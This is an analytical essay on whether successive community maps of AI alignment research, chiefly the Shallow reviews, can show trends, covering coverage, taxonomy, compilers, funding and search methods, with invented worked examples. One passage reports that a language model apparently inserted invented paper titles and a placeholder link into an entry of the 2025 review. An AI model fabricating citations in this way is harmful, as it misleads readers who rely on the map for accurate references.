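# Community Maps and Annual Reviews of AI Alignment Research as Evidence of Trends

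## What the maps are and what a trend claim requires

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm that their makers did not intend. Some researchers train language models to follow instructions or hold particular values. Others test what models can do, try to work out what they compute internally (interpretability), or build monitoring to catch a misbehaving system before it does damage (control). A smaller number study the mathematics of agents and goals. These researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at universities, government institutes and charities, or on their own. They publish their results as conference papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and no journal or database covers all of them.

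People make maps because of that scatter. Here, a map is any published list, directory or review of who is working on what in technical AI safety. Recent maps mostly sort the work into agendas, which are lines of research whose papers share methods, aims or people. A map can help a newcomer find a topic or a donor find something to fund.

Once a map has more than one edition, readers and compilers start comparing them. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises the pseudonymous reviewer Larks for drawing from a year's papers "coherent theses on how AI alignment research is evolving". In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Gavin Leech and colleagues wrote that the turn they had noted a year earlier, towards control instead of alignment, seemed to have continued. They may well be right, but a difference between two lists can come from the field or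 from the people making the lists, and readers can't tell which from the lists alone.

### Four kinds of map

An annual review covers a stated period and is then repeated for the next one. Larks wrote one for every year from 2016 to 2021, judging what each organisation had produced and comparing that with its budget. The series had lapsed by the end of 2023, when *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (Gavin Leech and colleagues, 2023) referred to "the late Larks reviews". That review became the first in a new series, which was apparently unplanned, since Leech ended the introduction with "See you in 5 years." The second edition followed after thirteen months, and the third, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a year after that.

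A one-off overview describes the field at a single moment and has no successor. The best-known is *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), in which Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland describe 24 approaches, with a rough staff size for most and their opinion of many. They spent about 75 hours on it. They warned that the length of a summary reflected how much they knew about the approach, and that they had included only a few academics.

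Directories list organisations, projects or proposals, usually without stating a period. Larsen and Lifland point to one kept by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. The website aisafety.world shows the field's organisations on an illustrated map, which the 2024 Shallow review used as its opening image. *Appendices to the live agendas*, the companion post to the 2023 review, includes AI-Plans, a site that collects proposals for aligning AI, among earlier lists, with the remark "mostly irrelevant". A directory is useful for finding people today but is a poor historical record, because whoever maintains it normally overwrites the old version.

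Lists of priorities agreed by a panel are borderline cases under the definition, because they set out what people ought to work on and only incidentally who is doing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and a large group of contributors, 2026) is the current example. The organisers started from the International AI Safety Report and other prioritisation frameworks, sent a draft to a steering committee and all conference participants, and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The document is meant to set out points of broad consensus, so it can omit an active but contested line of research and place one that few people work on near the top.

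| Map | Date | Kind | What one entry is | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larks's literature review and charity comparison | yearly, 2016 to 2021 | annual review | an organisation | helping donors choose between organisations |
| Larsen and Lifland | 2022 | one-off overview | a group, a person or a project | explaining who is doing what, and why |
| AI-Plans | 2023 | directory | a proposal | gathering alignment plans in one place |
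| Shallow review, first edition | 27 November 2023 | annual review | an agenda | showing where effort now goes; looking things up |
| aisafety.world | online by December 2024 | directory | mainly an organisation | showing the field at a glance |
| Shallow review, second edition | 29 December 2024 | annual review | an agenda | looking things up; orienting newcomers, policy staff and funders |
| Shallow review, third edition | 17 December 2025 | annual review | an agenda | looking things up; orienting newcomers; stylised facts |
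| Singapore Consensus | 2025; second edition July 2026 | panel priorities | a research problem | steering research investment and cooperation |

### What the compilers wanted

The three Shallow reviews differ somewhat in purpose, which matters when reading them as a series. The first opens by arguing that nobody can improve how a field divides its resources without knowing how it divides them now. Leech and colleagues complained that existing maps were mostly too old to help, and that the field had no common knowledge of which ideas people had abandoned, which they had merely renamed, and why. But they also called the post "mostly just a big index", and the questions they hoped it would answer are largely those of someone using an index, such as what happened to an exciting idea from a conference or who else is working on a topic. Only one of their examples, roughly how many people work on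 a thing, is about allocation.

By the second edition, the main aim was to help people look things up. The compilers wanted to help anyone find "that thing you vaguely remember reading about", show new researchers their options and the standing critiques, and tell policy people whom to ask for the real information. In the 2024 edition they still hoped to show funders what already had money and how much, but admitted that this "proves to be hard". The series had begun from the question of who gets what, but by the 2025 edition, two years later, the compilers had stopped collating public funding figures, one of the things readers would need to answer it. That edition also drops funders from its stated aims and adds a new aim, to produce "stylised facts, forests out of trees", which comes closer to describing the field as a whole.

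The Shallow reviews mostly serve as reference works, and someone compiling a reference work should search harder each year, fix headings that worked badly and add whatever readers said was missing. Measuring change requires repeating the previous year's search and headings, including their faults, so one list cannot fully serve both purposes.

### Is there a 2026 edition?

As of 7 October 2026, no fourth edition of the Shallow review has turned up. Its absence is weak evidence about the future of the series, because all three earlier editions came out between late November and late December.

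The next review may take another form. One of the compilers, replying to a reader under the 2025 edition, said they were thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual". No real-time version has turned up either. The 2025 review has a website where visitors can browse agendas with a paper count beside each, but it appears to be the same edition in a more convenient layout. Its counts match those in the post, including 34 papers for capability evaluations, 13 for autonomy evaluations and 6 for evaluations concerning weapons of mass destruction.

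*The Guardrail* is a separate website that pulls new papers from the preprint server arXiv every day, uses a language model to filter and tag them, and ranks ten of them each week for significance and novelty. Its counts can't be appended to those of the Shallow reviews, because it has a different compiler and a different filter, and it is mainly a feed of papers.

A live version of the Shallow review would help track trends by removing the delay between a paper's appearance and its listing. But it would also let the compilers change a heading at any time, with no new edition to mark the change, which would make trends harder to trace unless they kept dated copies. A commenter on the 2024 edition had already proposed a public GitHub repository to which researchers could submit corrections. This would help because GitHub keeps every past version of a file, so a later reader could recover the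 list as it stood on a given date and see which changes added new research and which only tidied the list.

### What has to hold still

Two editions can show a change in the field only if their unit, coverage and categories stay the same, or if someone measures how much these changed.

The unit is what one entry stands for. For Larks it was an organisation. Larsen and Lifland mixed several units: one of their 24 rows is DeepMind, with 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams, and another is roughly one person's project for a summer. The Shallow reviews count agendas, about 70 of them in 2025. Comparing 24 entries in 2022 with about 70 in 2025 would not show that the field had nearly tripled, because the first figure counts mostly groups and the second counts lines of work that may run through several groups at once. The 2024 edition calls an agenda "an odd unit" because it can be larger than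 one team and because researchers and agendas have a many-to-many relation.

Even within one series, entries differ greatly in size. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the 2023 review warns that they range from massive labs through individual researchers to "sparsely connected networks of people working on similar stuff". An entry can be one person studying the brain circuits behind social instincts, or the teams at most large AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. Losing either entry would lower the count of agendas by one.

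Coverage is the share of the relevant work that a map includes. It depends on where the compilers look and what they decide is in scope, and the scope rules can hide a trend. Societal resilience, for example, means preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI failures and misuse. In the 2026 Singapore document, Casper and Mindermann raise it to a fourth main area alongside the three from 2025 (risk assessment, development and control), citing growing numbers of incidents. Arb Research ruled resilience and misuse out of scope. If research on resilience doubled next year, a fourth Shallow review with the same scope would not show the increase, and a reader who thought the review covered all of AI safety would conclude that nothing had changed.

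The same example shows how a change in categories can look like a change in research. Casper and Mindermann describe a decision to draw resilience out "as its own section", so a reader who compares the contents pages of the two Singapore reports sees a new area of research. The decision is evidence of what the panel now thinks urgent, but not of whether more people were working on resilience in 2026 than in 2025. The Shallow reviews also rearrange their headings between editions, and Arb Research say that the 2025 taxonomy (the scheme of categories) is "specific to this year" and will need adapting.

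### From listed entries to activity

A simple identity keeps these influences apart. For any heading in any edition,

listed entries = activity × coverage × share.

Activity is the number of items, such as papers, that researchers produced on a line of work in the period, under a definition that stays fixed from edition to edition. Coverage is the fraction of those items that the compilers found and included. Share is the number of entries under the heading divided by the number of included items that belong to the line of work. If the taxonomy puts half of those items under another heading, the share is one half.

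The numbers below are invented. They concern a line of work, such as research on honesty in language models, and the heading under which a map lists it.

| Case | Papers really written | Coverage | Share placed under the heading | Entries listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition 1 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| Edition 2a: better search, broader heading | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Edition 2b: much better search | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
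| Edition 2c: the field doubled | 200 | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Edition 2d: the field doubled, the heading split | 200 | 40% | 25% | 20 |

In case 2a, the list doubles even though the field has produced no more papers. The compilers searched a little better, which multiplies the list by 1.25, and broadened the heading, which multiplies it by 1.6. Together, these changes double the list (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). A reader who sees only the lists cannot tell 2a from 2b or 2c. In case 2d, the field doubles but the list stays the same length because the compilers moved half of the material to a new heading.

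Dividing one edition's figures by the other's shows that growth in activity equals growth in the list, divided by growth in coverage and by growth in share. A trend claim therefore does not require knowing coverage exactly, only how much it changed, and even a rough range is useful. Suppose a list doubles, the heading keeps its meaning, and the compilers' description of their search suggests that coverage rose by a factor of between 1.25 and 2. Then activity grew by between 0 and 60 per cent. That range is wide, but it excludes the doubling that the raw list seemed to show.

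Arb Research come close to stating the identity when they explain why the 2025 edition has so many more links than its predecessors: "We looked harder and the field has grown." Here they attribute the increase to both coverage and activity, without separating how much each contributed.

The share can also exceed one when a heading includes papers from outside the line of work or lists the same paper more than once. The 2023 edition was meant to assign each piece of work to a single cluster, but in the 2025 edition people and papers may appear in several places. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper on training models not to pursue hidden goals, appears in the 2025 edition under OpenAI, under evaluations of scheming, and under "Various Redteams", the heading for deliberate attacks on models. That last heading also lists a paper on agentic misalignment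 twice. Cross-listing helps people browse, but adding up the headings counts some papers two or three times, and listing papers under more headings lengthens the lists without any new research.

Some readers compare each agenda's share of the map instead of the totals, which avoids the coverage problem only if a better search raises every agenda's count in the same proportion. That seldom happens, because some lines of work appear on the forums that compilers already read and others appear in academic venues. The 2024 edition describes a new effort to search conferences and arXiv for work that does not appear on the usual forums, and acknowledges that academic work remains hard to find. In another invented example, two lines of work each produce 100 papers in both years. The compilers find 80 per cent of the forum-based papers both times, but their coverage of the academic papers rises from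 20 to 60 per cent. The academic line therefore goes from 20 of 100 entries to 60 of 140, or from 20 to about 43 per cent of the map, even though neither line's output has changed.

Finally, activity is a count of items and doesn't measure their worth. One commenter told Leech and colleagues not to make the review at all, arguing that its length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. They made it anyway, and warned near the top of the 2024 edition that "activity is not the same as progress".

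## Who compiles the maps and who pays for them

The 2023 Shallow review included an agenda if Gavin Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. Leech said the list was probably a couple of months behind because he didn't go to parties. A year later the compilers gave their criterion as "vibes: whether it seems relevant to us". Under either rule, coverage depends on who is compiling, so a change of team can change which work is included even if the research itself hasn't changed.

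### From one author to a team

Leech says he wrote the whole of the 2023 edition, though a contributor with the username Stag helped by telling one researcher where a figure about his funding had come from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is credited to technicalities (Leech's username), Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine and Dr. David Mathers. The 2025 edition is a project of Leech's organisation, Arb Research, whose team divided the agendas among themselves. Tomáš Gavenčiak is one of its authors. LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the reviews, lists it among his posts, and when a reader asked how much AI had helped to write it, he answered that it "was written entirely by us".

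| Edition | Compilers | Outside readers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gavin Leech, with help from Stag | 26 people thanked | none |
| 2024 | Leech, Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine, Dr. David Mathers | 14 people thanked | Manifund donors; top-up from Open Philanthropy |
| 2025 | an Arb Research team including Leech and Gavenčiak | 10 friends, then 50 researchers asked; 34 people thanked by name | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy renamed) |

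In 2023, before he helped compile the map, Gavenčiak was listed under two agendas of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), one on how language models interact and one on how small agents combine into larger ones. Leech estimated that each had four full-time people, with about $300,000 in funding for the first and perhaps $425,000 for the second. By 2025, ACS appeared under two agendas in a new section called "Multi-agent first". Jan Kulveit, Gavenčiak's colleague on both 2023 agendas, has outputs under at least six headings.

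Leech disclosed his own ties in a 2023 post. He often worked with ACS and PIBBSS, a programme that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, and had worked with the team behind shard theory, another listed agenda. Lightspeed, a grant programme, had given Arb an open-ended grant. The same post praises PIBBSS and recommends Lightspeed to readers with large sums to give.

None of this shows favouritism, and one entry counts against it, because in 2024 Leech and his co-authors put ACS's work on language-model interactions in the graveyard, the list of agendas they believed inactive. The 2025 multi-agent section also includes plenty of work with no visible link to ACS, such as papers on legal interpretation and on democratic oversight of AI.

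A more plausible effect is that specialists see finer distinctions in their own area. The multi-agent section has six agendas, with staff estimates totalling 40 to 65 full-time people. Red-teaming has only one heading, although the same edition estimates that more than 100 people work on it and lists 57 outputs. A team that specialised in red-teaming might have split it into several. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025) is a one-person scheme by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), who calls it "likely biased" towards the areas he or she knows best. Its first subheading is value learning and specification, which is close to the reward-learning research that Leech had listed as CHAI's, though that could simply be a sensible place to start.

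### Asking people who are already on the map

For all three Shallow reviews, the compilers asked researchers to check their drafts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* thanks Vanessa Kosoy, Nora Ammann and Erik Jenner, among others, and prints some of the disagreements as footnotes, including Kosoy's complaint about "a very myopic view" of which systems will matter. In 2025, ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about 80 pages. After editing it, the team asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts closest to their expertise. The team also checked with people from most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing, in case it had missed something.

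People who work on an agenda are usually the best judges of whether its entry is accurate. They are less useful for finding out what is missing, because they mostly know the same people as the compilers do. At least 12 of the 26 people thanked in the 2023 edition are also named in it under an agenda or organisation. Of the 34 thanked by name in 2025, 12 had also been thanked in an earlier edition. Another seven (Owain Evans, Stephen Casper, Caspar Oesterheld, Adam Shai, John Wentworth, Vika Krakovna and Mary Phuong) had already been named under an entry, so at least 19 of the 34 had appeared in the series before. The rest include some newcomers, and the list of thanks doesn't include everyone who was asked, so the proportion among the 50 could be higher or lower.

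An invented example shows how reviewing can make a map more lopsided. Suppose a draft omits ten agendas from the compilers' own circle and ten from outside it. Fifty people review the draft, 45 from inside the circle and five from outside. Each has a 5 per cent chance of noticing any given omission from their own side and no chance of noticing one from the other. The chance that at least one reviewer notices a given omission is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90 per cent, for an inside agenda and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, for an outside one. On average, the reviewers would restore about nine inside agendas and two outside ones, so the final map would still omit about one inside agenda and eight outside ones.

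Arb Research's 2025 keyword search of arXiv works against this, since it can find papers by people nobody on the team has met. But offers of help also come from within the network without any effort from the compilers. In a comment on the 2025 edition, a reader offered alumni of PIBBSS, a group the compilers already knew well, as "a good group to have on standby" for adding entries.

### The "LessWrong bias" exchange

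The sharpest public argument about the compilers' circle was in the comments on the 2023 edition. A critic wrote that the sciences of cooperation, game theory and governance are mature fields with many academics, and that picking a few projects familiar to LessWrong readers was "just reinforcing the bubble". The critic saw the same "LessWrong bias" in the omission of work on making society stable enough to cope with very powerful AI. The critic also cited 16 projects as examples of purely technical work that nobody on the site talked about. They were funded under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant programme. Each had received between $250,000 and $800,000 and employed a team of academics at American universities.

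Leech accepted part of this. He added a line about one cluster of projects, called ecosystems of intelligence, and agreed that the site had been biased against social approaches until the previous year. He said he had left out governance and political economy because the post was already unmanageable, not because the people who study them were outsiders. Sharon Li was the only NSF researcher whose work seemed to him relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, but he was happy to be corrected.

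The critic replied that people dispute whether there is a sharp line between AGI safety and the safety of present systems, and that most of the projects looked potentially relevant from their abstracts. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in AI safety, was also a partner in the programme and its staff helped to assess the projects, so the critic thought it was unlikely to have chosen many irrelevant ones. Leech answered that he might write a second review if the funder provided the money.

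The critic was right about coverage, and Leech had more or less said so in the post, admitting that he hadn't sought out the notable amount of work by ordinary labs and academics who don't call it alignment. The 16 grants total between $4 million and $12.8 million, while the same edition has a full entry on a one-person prediction project with $33,200. The small project may be more relevant to AGI, but somebody had read about it closely enough to judge, and judging by Leech's reply, the NSF teams seem to have received far less attention.

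Leech has the better case on relevance. A map of AGI safety has to leave out some work on making software reliable, or it would cover engineering in general. The appeal to Open Philanthropy is also weak, because a funder can support a project for reasons that have little to do with the scope of someone else's list.

In 2024 the programme got its own entry, which lists $18 million granted that year and a staff estimate of "10+". The compilers describe it as paying academics or near-academics to do roughly classical safety engineering on AI, including work on autonomous vehicles. The entry names two people, Sharon Li and Dan Hendrycks. The grants that the critic pointed to already existed in 2023, but Leech had seen them and decided not to list them. A reader comparing the two editions might therefore wrongly conclude that academic safety engineering began in 2024.

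### What the money could bias

Leech wrote the first edition without funding. He and his colleagues funded the second with donations through Manifund, a website where people fund individual projects, and Open Philanthropy topped up the sum. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, paid for the third.

Coefficient Giving also funds much of the research the map describes. The 2025 edition lists it as a funder of at least 15 of the roughly 70 agendas, seven times under its new name and eight times under its old one, so counting funders by name would make one large donor look like two medium-sized ones. The map also lists two of the funder's calls for proposals among the research outputs. One, which offered $40 million across 21 research areas, is under capability evaluations. The other, which describes what the funder wants to support, is under red-teaming.

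Funding could bias a map in several ways. Compilers who hope for another grant may criticise the funder's favourite agendas less, or hesitate to call one dead. They may adopt headings that match the funder's programme areas. They may also hear more about the funder's grantees, and so unintentionally give those grantees' agendas more coverage.

Nothing in the three editions shows that any of this happened. Open Philanthropy was already named as the funder under at least six entries in 2023, when it was paying nothing for the map, so its prominence doesn't come from sponsorship. The entry for the NSF programme looks the most suspicious, because Open Philanthropy co-sponsored the programme and it was added in the first edition that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for. But the critic's complaint came between that edition and the previous one, and explains the addition at least as well. The compilers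 had struggled with public funding figures a year before they dropped them in 2025, so the new sponsor need not be the reason, and they still name the funder wherever they think it applies.

Whether funding affects inclusion can be partly tested, because Arb Research published their code and some 3,300 candidate links, about 700 of which made it into the review. Someone could take the candidate papers whose authors acknowledge a grant from the funder, match each with an unfunded paper on a similar topic, and compare how often the two kinds were included. A difference would be ambiguous, because the compilers and the funder belong to the same community and may just agree about what is relevant. Finding no difference would greatly weaken the worry about inclusion, though the worry about headings and tone might remain.

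### Corrections by the people listed

The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. One commenter on the first edition, who had written three considered assessments of other people's agendas, reported that each took around 100 hours. With only an hour or two per entry, compilers have to rely on what a group has published about itself, and on the group to point out any mistakes.

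Groups do complain, and their corrections can change a trend. The learning-theoretic agenda, on which Vanessa Kosoy works, aims to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The 2023 edition at first gave it three to six full-time staff. Leech changed the figure to 2 after a member of the group wrote that they had about two, plus another major contributor. The 2025 estimate is 3. That is a fall of a third from the midpoint of the original range, 4.5, but a rise of a half from the corrected figure. If the "major contributor" of 2023 is counted as a person, there was no change.

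Other corrections decided whether an agenda appeared on the map. Steve Byrnes, who works on social instincts, had an entry in 2023 but none in the 2024 edition when it was first published. He pointed this out in the comments, and the compilers put him back. A researcher who had worked under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Leech in 2023 that people were still actively reverse-engineering language models by hand, and the entry now includes a note that this research is "alive and well". Alex Altair corrected his agenda's staff estimate, its list of people and the compilers' guess at how hard he expected alignment to be.

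Sometimes a listed researcher learns about a grant after the compiler does. In 2023, a researcher objected that Leech had credited him with a $68,000 grant from Lightspeed when he had been rejected. Another commenter had heard that a related fund had posted the awards too early. About a week later, the researcher reported that Lightspeed had told him he would get a grant after all.

In 2025, someone from AE Studio, a consultancy with its own safety agenda, pointed out that the three outputs listed in its entry had working links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that didn't seem to exist, and the web address given for it was plainly a placeholder. The commenter suspected that text from a language model had slipped through review, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research says it uses language models for one simple task at a time and watches the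 results closely.

At least one other entry has errors, though milder ones. A paper on inoculation prompting (telling a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) appears under its own heading as the work of Nevan Wichers and colleagues, but under "Synthetic data for alignment" the same title is listed with Said Boulite as lead author. AE Studio had an obvious reason to check its entry, but nobody has the same reason to check a heading that covers dozens of unconnected academics. The map's accuracy therefore probably varies with how many of the people listed under each heading read LessWrong. Anyone comparing an early copy with a later edition could mistake a correction from one of them for a change in the field.

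### Wanting to look good

One commenter thanked Leech for the 2023 map and predicted that it would be "a rare moment of clarity", because updates take a lot of effort and the map was now "subject to optimization pressure". The commenter didn't explain the second reason, but presumably meant that once researchers know that donors and employers consult a list, they will try to look good on it. They might publish a manifesto to qualify as an agenda, adopt a fashionable label, or ask the compilers to drop an unflattering critique.

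Researchers have an incentive to be listed. Leech invited anyone he had missed to "draw attention to yourself", and the 2024 compilers acknowledged that treating the field as a set of agendas excludes anything without a manifesto. One independent researcher commented on that edition, describing a project that nobody was funding and asking to be in the spreadsheet. In 2023, somebody replying for MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, thanked Leech for his praise and said the list would help with planning the next summer's intake. If MATS trains people in the areas one edition shows, some of their work will appear in the next, and the map will have helped cause the trend it records.

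So far the visible behaviour is better than the prediction. The learning-theoretic group asked Leech to lower its staff estimate and, in the same comment, to add two missing funders. A group studying game theory for AI submitted a criticism of its own plan for the 2023 edition, that it is "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI", and the criticism remained in the 2024 edition. A reader asked the 2024 compilers to delete a critique of guaranteed safe AI, an agenda that seeks mathematical assurances about what a system will do. The compilers kept the critique and put the reader's objection in a footnote. When a reader asked for more names under a university group, Leech added them but said that being named "isn't meant as an honorific".

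These comments are all public, however, and people rarely admit in public that they exaggerate their work. If the pressure is real, it would show up earlier, in how researchers title their papers and describe their aims, and a compiler with an hour per entry would be unlikely to notice it.

In the 2023 comments, a reader suggested a community wiki in which researchers supply "endorsed representations" of their own work. This would remove many errors like those in the AE Studio entry. But it would also put the people with the most to gain in charge of describing each agenda, so an independent editor would still have to decide what to include and which criticisms are fair.

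### When the compiler stops

Leech gave no reason for the end of Larks's series, so any explanation, such as lack of time, loss of interest or a field that had grown too big for one reader, would be a guess. As a result of its ending, neither series has an annual review for 2022. Larsen and Lifland's overview fills only part of the gap.

Larks was the only author and applied roughly the same judgement every year, so a change in Larks's opinion of an organisation was more likely to reflect a change in the organisation than it would have been under a rotating team. But nobody else could take over that judgement. Leech started again with a different unit, so the two series can't be combined into one that runs from 2016 to 2025.

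The Shallow review is somewhat better protected because it has several compilers, a paying sponsor and, since 2025, public code and data. Leech is the only person known to have worked on all three editions. Stag helped with the first and shares the byline of the second, but Stag's part in the third is unclear. Arb Research estimate that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year, and expect that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop being sensible, even with help from language models. A successor could rerun the search from the published code, but would have to redo the decisions the team made in its full manual pass over the results.

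## How entries are found and why the lists grow

Leech and his co-authors started the 2024 edition from the 2023 list, set aside agendas that had published nothing new, and then looked for additions. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, they scraped relevant papers from arXiv and machine-learning conferences. They also scraped every post on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical research, and reviewed the top 100 by karma (readers' votes) and novelty.

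Because each team starts from the previous list, somebody has to discover an agenda only once. After that, the compilers look it up again every year until they decide it is dead. A team that searched equally hard each year would therefore probably still cover more of the field each time, since it would add new finds to the old ones. The limit of 100 posts, however, can hide growth in that part of the search, because the compilers would still have reviewed 100 if twice as many good posts had appeared that year.

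### The 2025 search

The 2025 team dropped that limit and looked in many more places. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, gives the sources.

| Step | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | the 2023 list | the 2024 list, the team's own knowledge, links saved during the year |
| arXiv | "relevant papers", with no query given | papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract; all papers by about 120 researchers |
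| Forums | all Alignment Forum posts, top 100 reviewed | all Alignment Forum posts; all LessWrong posts under "AI" |
| Elsewhere | machine-learning conferences | link collections by Gasteiger, Paleka, Lenz and Zvi; some conference and workshop pages; a year of Twitter, ad hoc |
| Selection | the compilers' sense of relevance | a language model filters and sorts, then people check what is left |
| Time per entry | about one hour | about two hours |
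| Links in the review | about 300 | about 800 |

The search phrases matter because many academics work on safety without using the field's vocabulary. The 2025 keyword search misses a paper whose authors call their subject "robustness", so that paper enters the map only if one of the 120 researchers wrote it or somebody else linked to it.

A list can also grow because researchers' vocabulary changes. Suppose academics write 1,000 relevant papers in each of two years, and the share that mention "AI safety" in the abstract rises from 30 to 45 per cent because the term has become respectable. The same query for that term would return 300 papers in the first year and 450 in the second. The compiler would report 50 per cent growth, even though the number of relevant papers had not changed.

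Arb Research added "steerability" to its searches because some academics use it as a competing term for alignment. The 2025 edition lists a paper on "in-context steerability" and another on the steerability of reward models. Whether or not the new search term found them, their inclusion is poor evidence that researchers were working more on steering models.

The team's descriptions of the query don't quite match. The list of sources gives the three phrases, but the list of changes mentions a scrape on the single word "alignment", a far broader query, after which the team had to remove papers about sequence indexing. The published code is the better guide for anyone who wants to repeat the search.

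Searching by the list of 120 researchers finds relevant papers regardless of their vocabulary, but it favours people the compilers already know. A later team that reuses the list will miss newcomers unless it updates the names, which would change the search.

### What the language model threw away

Arb Research first collected links by hand. After around 300, they built software to crawl the sources and used a language model to extract details such as titles, drop irrelevant links and suggest an agenda for each remaining link. An apparently earlier version of their post gives the number as around 500, so these figures are rough. The automated pass left systematic gaps, and the team ended up reviewing and reclassifying the links by hand.

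However, the compilers went through only the links that had survived the filter. They call the filtering conservative, which presumably means that the model kept doubtful cases, but a relevant paper that it wrongly discarded could enter the review only if somebody on the team knew of it. A later team could estimate this loss with little effort by checking a random sample of the discarded links. If the model had discarded 2,000 links and three out of a sample of 100 belonged in the review, the compilers could report that the filter had lost about 60 papers. If they also noted which topics the three were about, readers would know whether the loss was worse for some agendas than for others.

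The compilers had little time for each entry, even after it doubled to two hours. At that rate, about 70 agendas take 140 hours, or about ten minutes for each of some 800 links. The same 140 hours also had to cover describing each agenda, estimating its staff and looking for criticism of it.

The compilers searched for criticism separately, using links from other LessWrong posts, Google Scholar's lists of citing papers, the web-link tool Ahrefs and manual searches. They generally left out criticism made on social networks, and warn that their coverage is "likely severely lacking". If an entry lists no critiques, there may still be some that the compilers missed.

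### What the scope rules leave out

The 2024 compilers left out technical governance, AI policy and activism, and said this was "even more of a omission than it was last year" because more people had moved into that work. The 2025 compilers excluded more topics: misuse, policy, strategy, intelligence-gathering from public sources, resilience, indirect risks, AI rights, general capability tests, standards, legislation, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity.

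The compilers don't apply these exclusions strictly. General capability tests are out of scope, but the 2025 edition has 34 outputs under "Capability evals" and five more under "AGI metrics". Misuse is also out of scope, but tests of whether models could help someone build a biological weapon have their own heading. These choices are defensible, because a safety researcher may need to know what a model can do, and the same safeguard may stop both a malicious user and a misbehaving model. But if next year's compilers took the exclusions more literally, they could remove dozens of links even if the research had not changed.

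Unpublished work is harder to cover. Both teams used only public information. In 2025 the compilers mostly used papers and blog posts, and left out sources such as private documents and Discord chats. They tried to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but say they mostly failed and captured problems that someone can already write a paper about.

This may hide changes at the large companies. The first item under OpenAI in the 2025 edition is a remark that the company's 60-page system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now contain much of its public safety work. If a company that used to write ten papers a year moved the same experiments into two system cards, its list would shrink even though its research hadn't changed. The list would shrink in the same way if the company stopped publishing the experiments.

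### Where the extra 500 links came from

Arb Research count about 200 links in the 2023 edition, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. They attribute the increase to searching harder and to the field growing, but they estimate only the field's growth, at around 20 per cent a year.

From 2024 to 2025 the list grew from 300 links to 800, a factor of 2.67. As a first estimate, if the field's output grew by a factor of 1.2, repeating the 2024 search a year later would have found about 360 links. The other 440 would have come from searching more widely, spending longer on each entry, moving the boundaries of the subject or listing the same work more often. These other causes would account for growth by a factor of 2.67 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.2. In the previous year the list grew by a factor of 1.5, which leaves 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25, so the map changed far more between the second and third editions than between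 the first and second.

The estimate assumes that the 20 per cent applies to papers and posts, though it is unclear from the sentence what is growing, and the number of researchers can rise at a different rate from the number of papers. It also assumes that the totals are exact, though the compilers rounded them, and that both editions cover a year and count links in the same way. The next table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

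| What changes | Growth in the list | Growth in research output | Left for search, scope and listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: Arb Research's own figures | 2.67 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| The 2025 total is 700 | 2.33 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Output grew by 50 per cent | 2.67 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| The totals were really 350 and 750 | 2.14 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The totals were really 250 and 850 | 3.40 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| The 2024 edition covers 13 months | 2.89 per month | 1.2 | 2.4 |

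Even a total of 700 and 50 per cent growth in research output together leave a factor of about 1.6 unexplained. If the search explained none of the increase, researchers would have had to produce between 2.3 and 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the increase almost certainly comes from how the compilers made the map.

In the methods section, the team report that about 700 of the scraped links were included. They also added links by hand, which could account for the difference between 700 and 800. Alternatively, 800 may be the number of listings and 700 roughly the number of separate works, since the output counts beside the 2025 headings add up to 826, including repeats.

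It is also unclear which of the two the 2024 figure of 300 corresponds to. That edition has repeats too, and a reader found the Center for AI Safety listed twice in the accompanying spreadsheet, once under its full name and once as CAIS. Some of the increase in 2025 comes from the new section on companies, which has 54 listings, many of them papers that also appear under an agenda.

These factors can also be used to judge the growth of a single heading. Sparse coding is a way of breaking down a language model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret, and both editions describe it in almost the same words. The 2024 edition lists 17 outputs for it and the 2025 edition lists 44, a 2.6-fold increase that is slightly less than the growth of the whole list. If the wider search increased every topic's count by the same factor, research on sparse coding grew by only about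 17 per cent, close to the field's average.

But the wider search probably favoured academic subjects, so the true figure for sparse coding could well be lower than 17 per cent, or even negative. A heading has to grow by much more than 2.7 times before the increase is evidence that its subject has become more popular, and even then somebody should check whether the new search terms favoured it.

### The month that both editions searched

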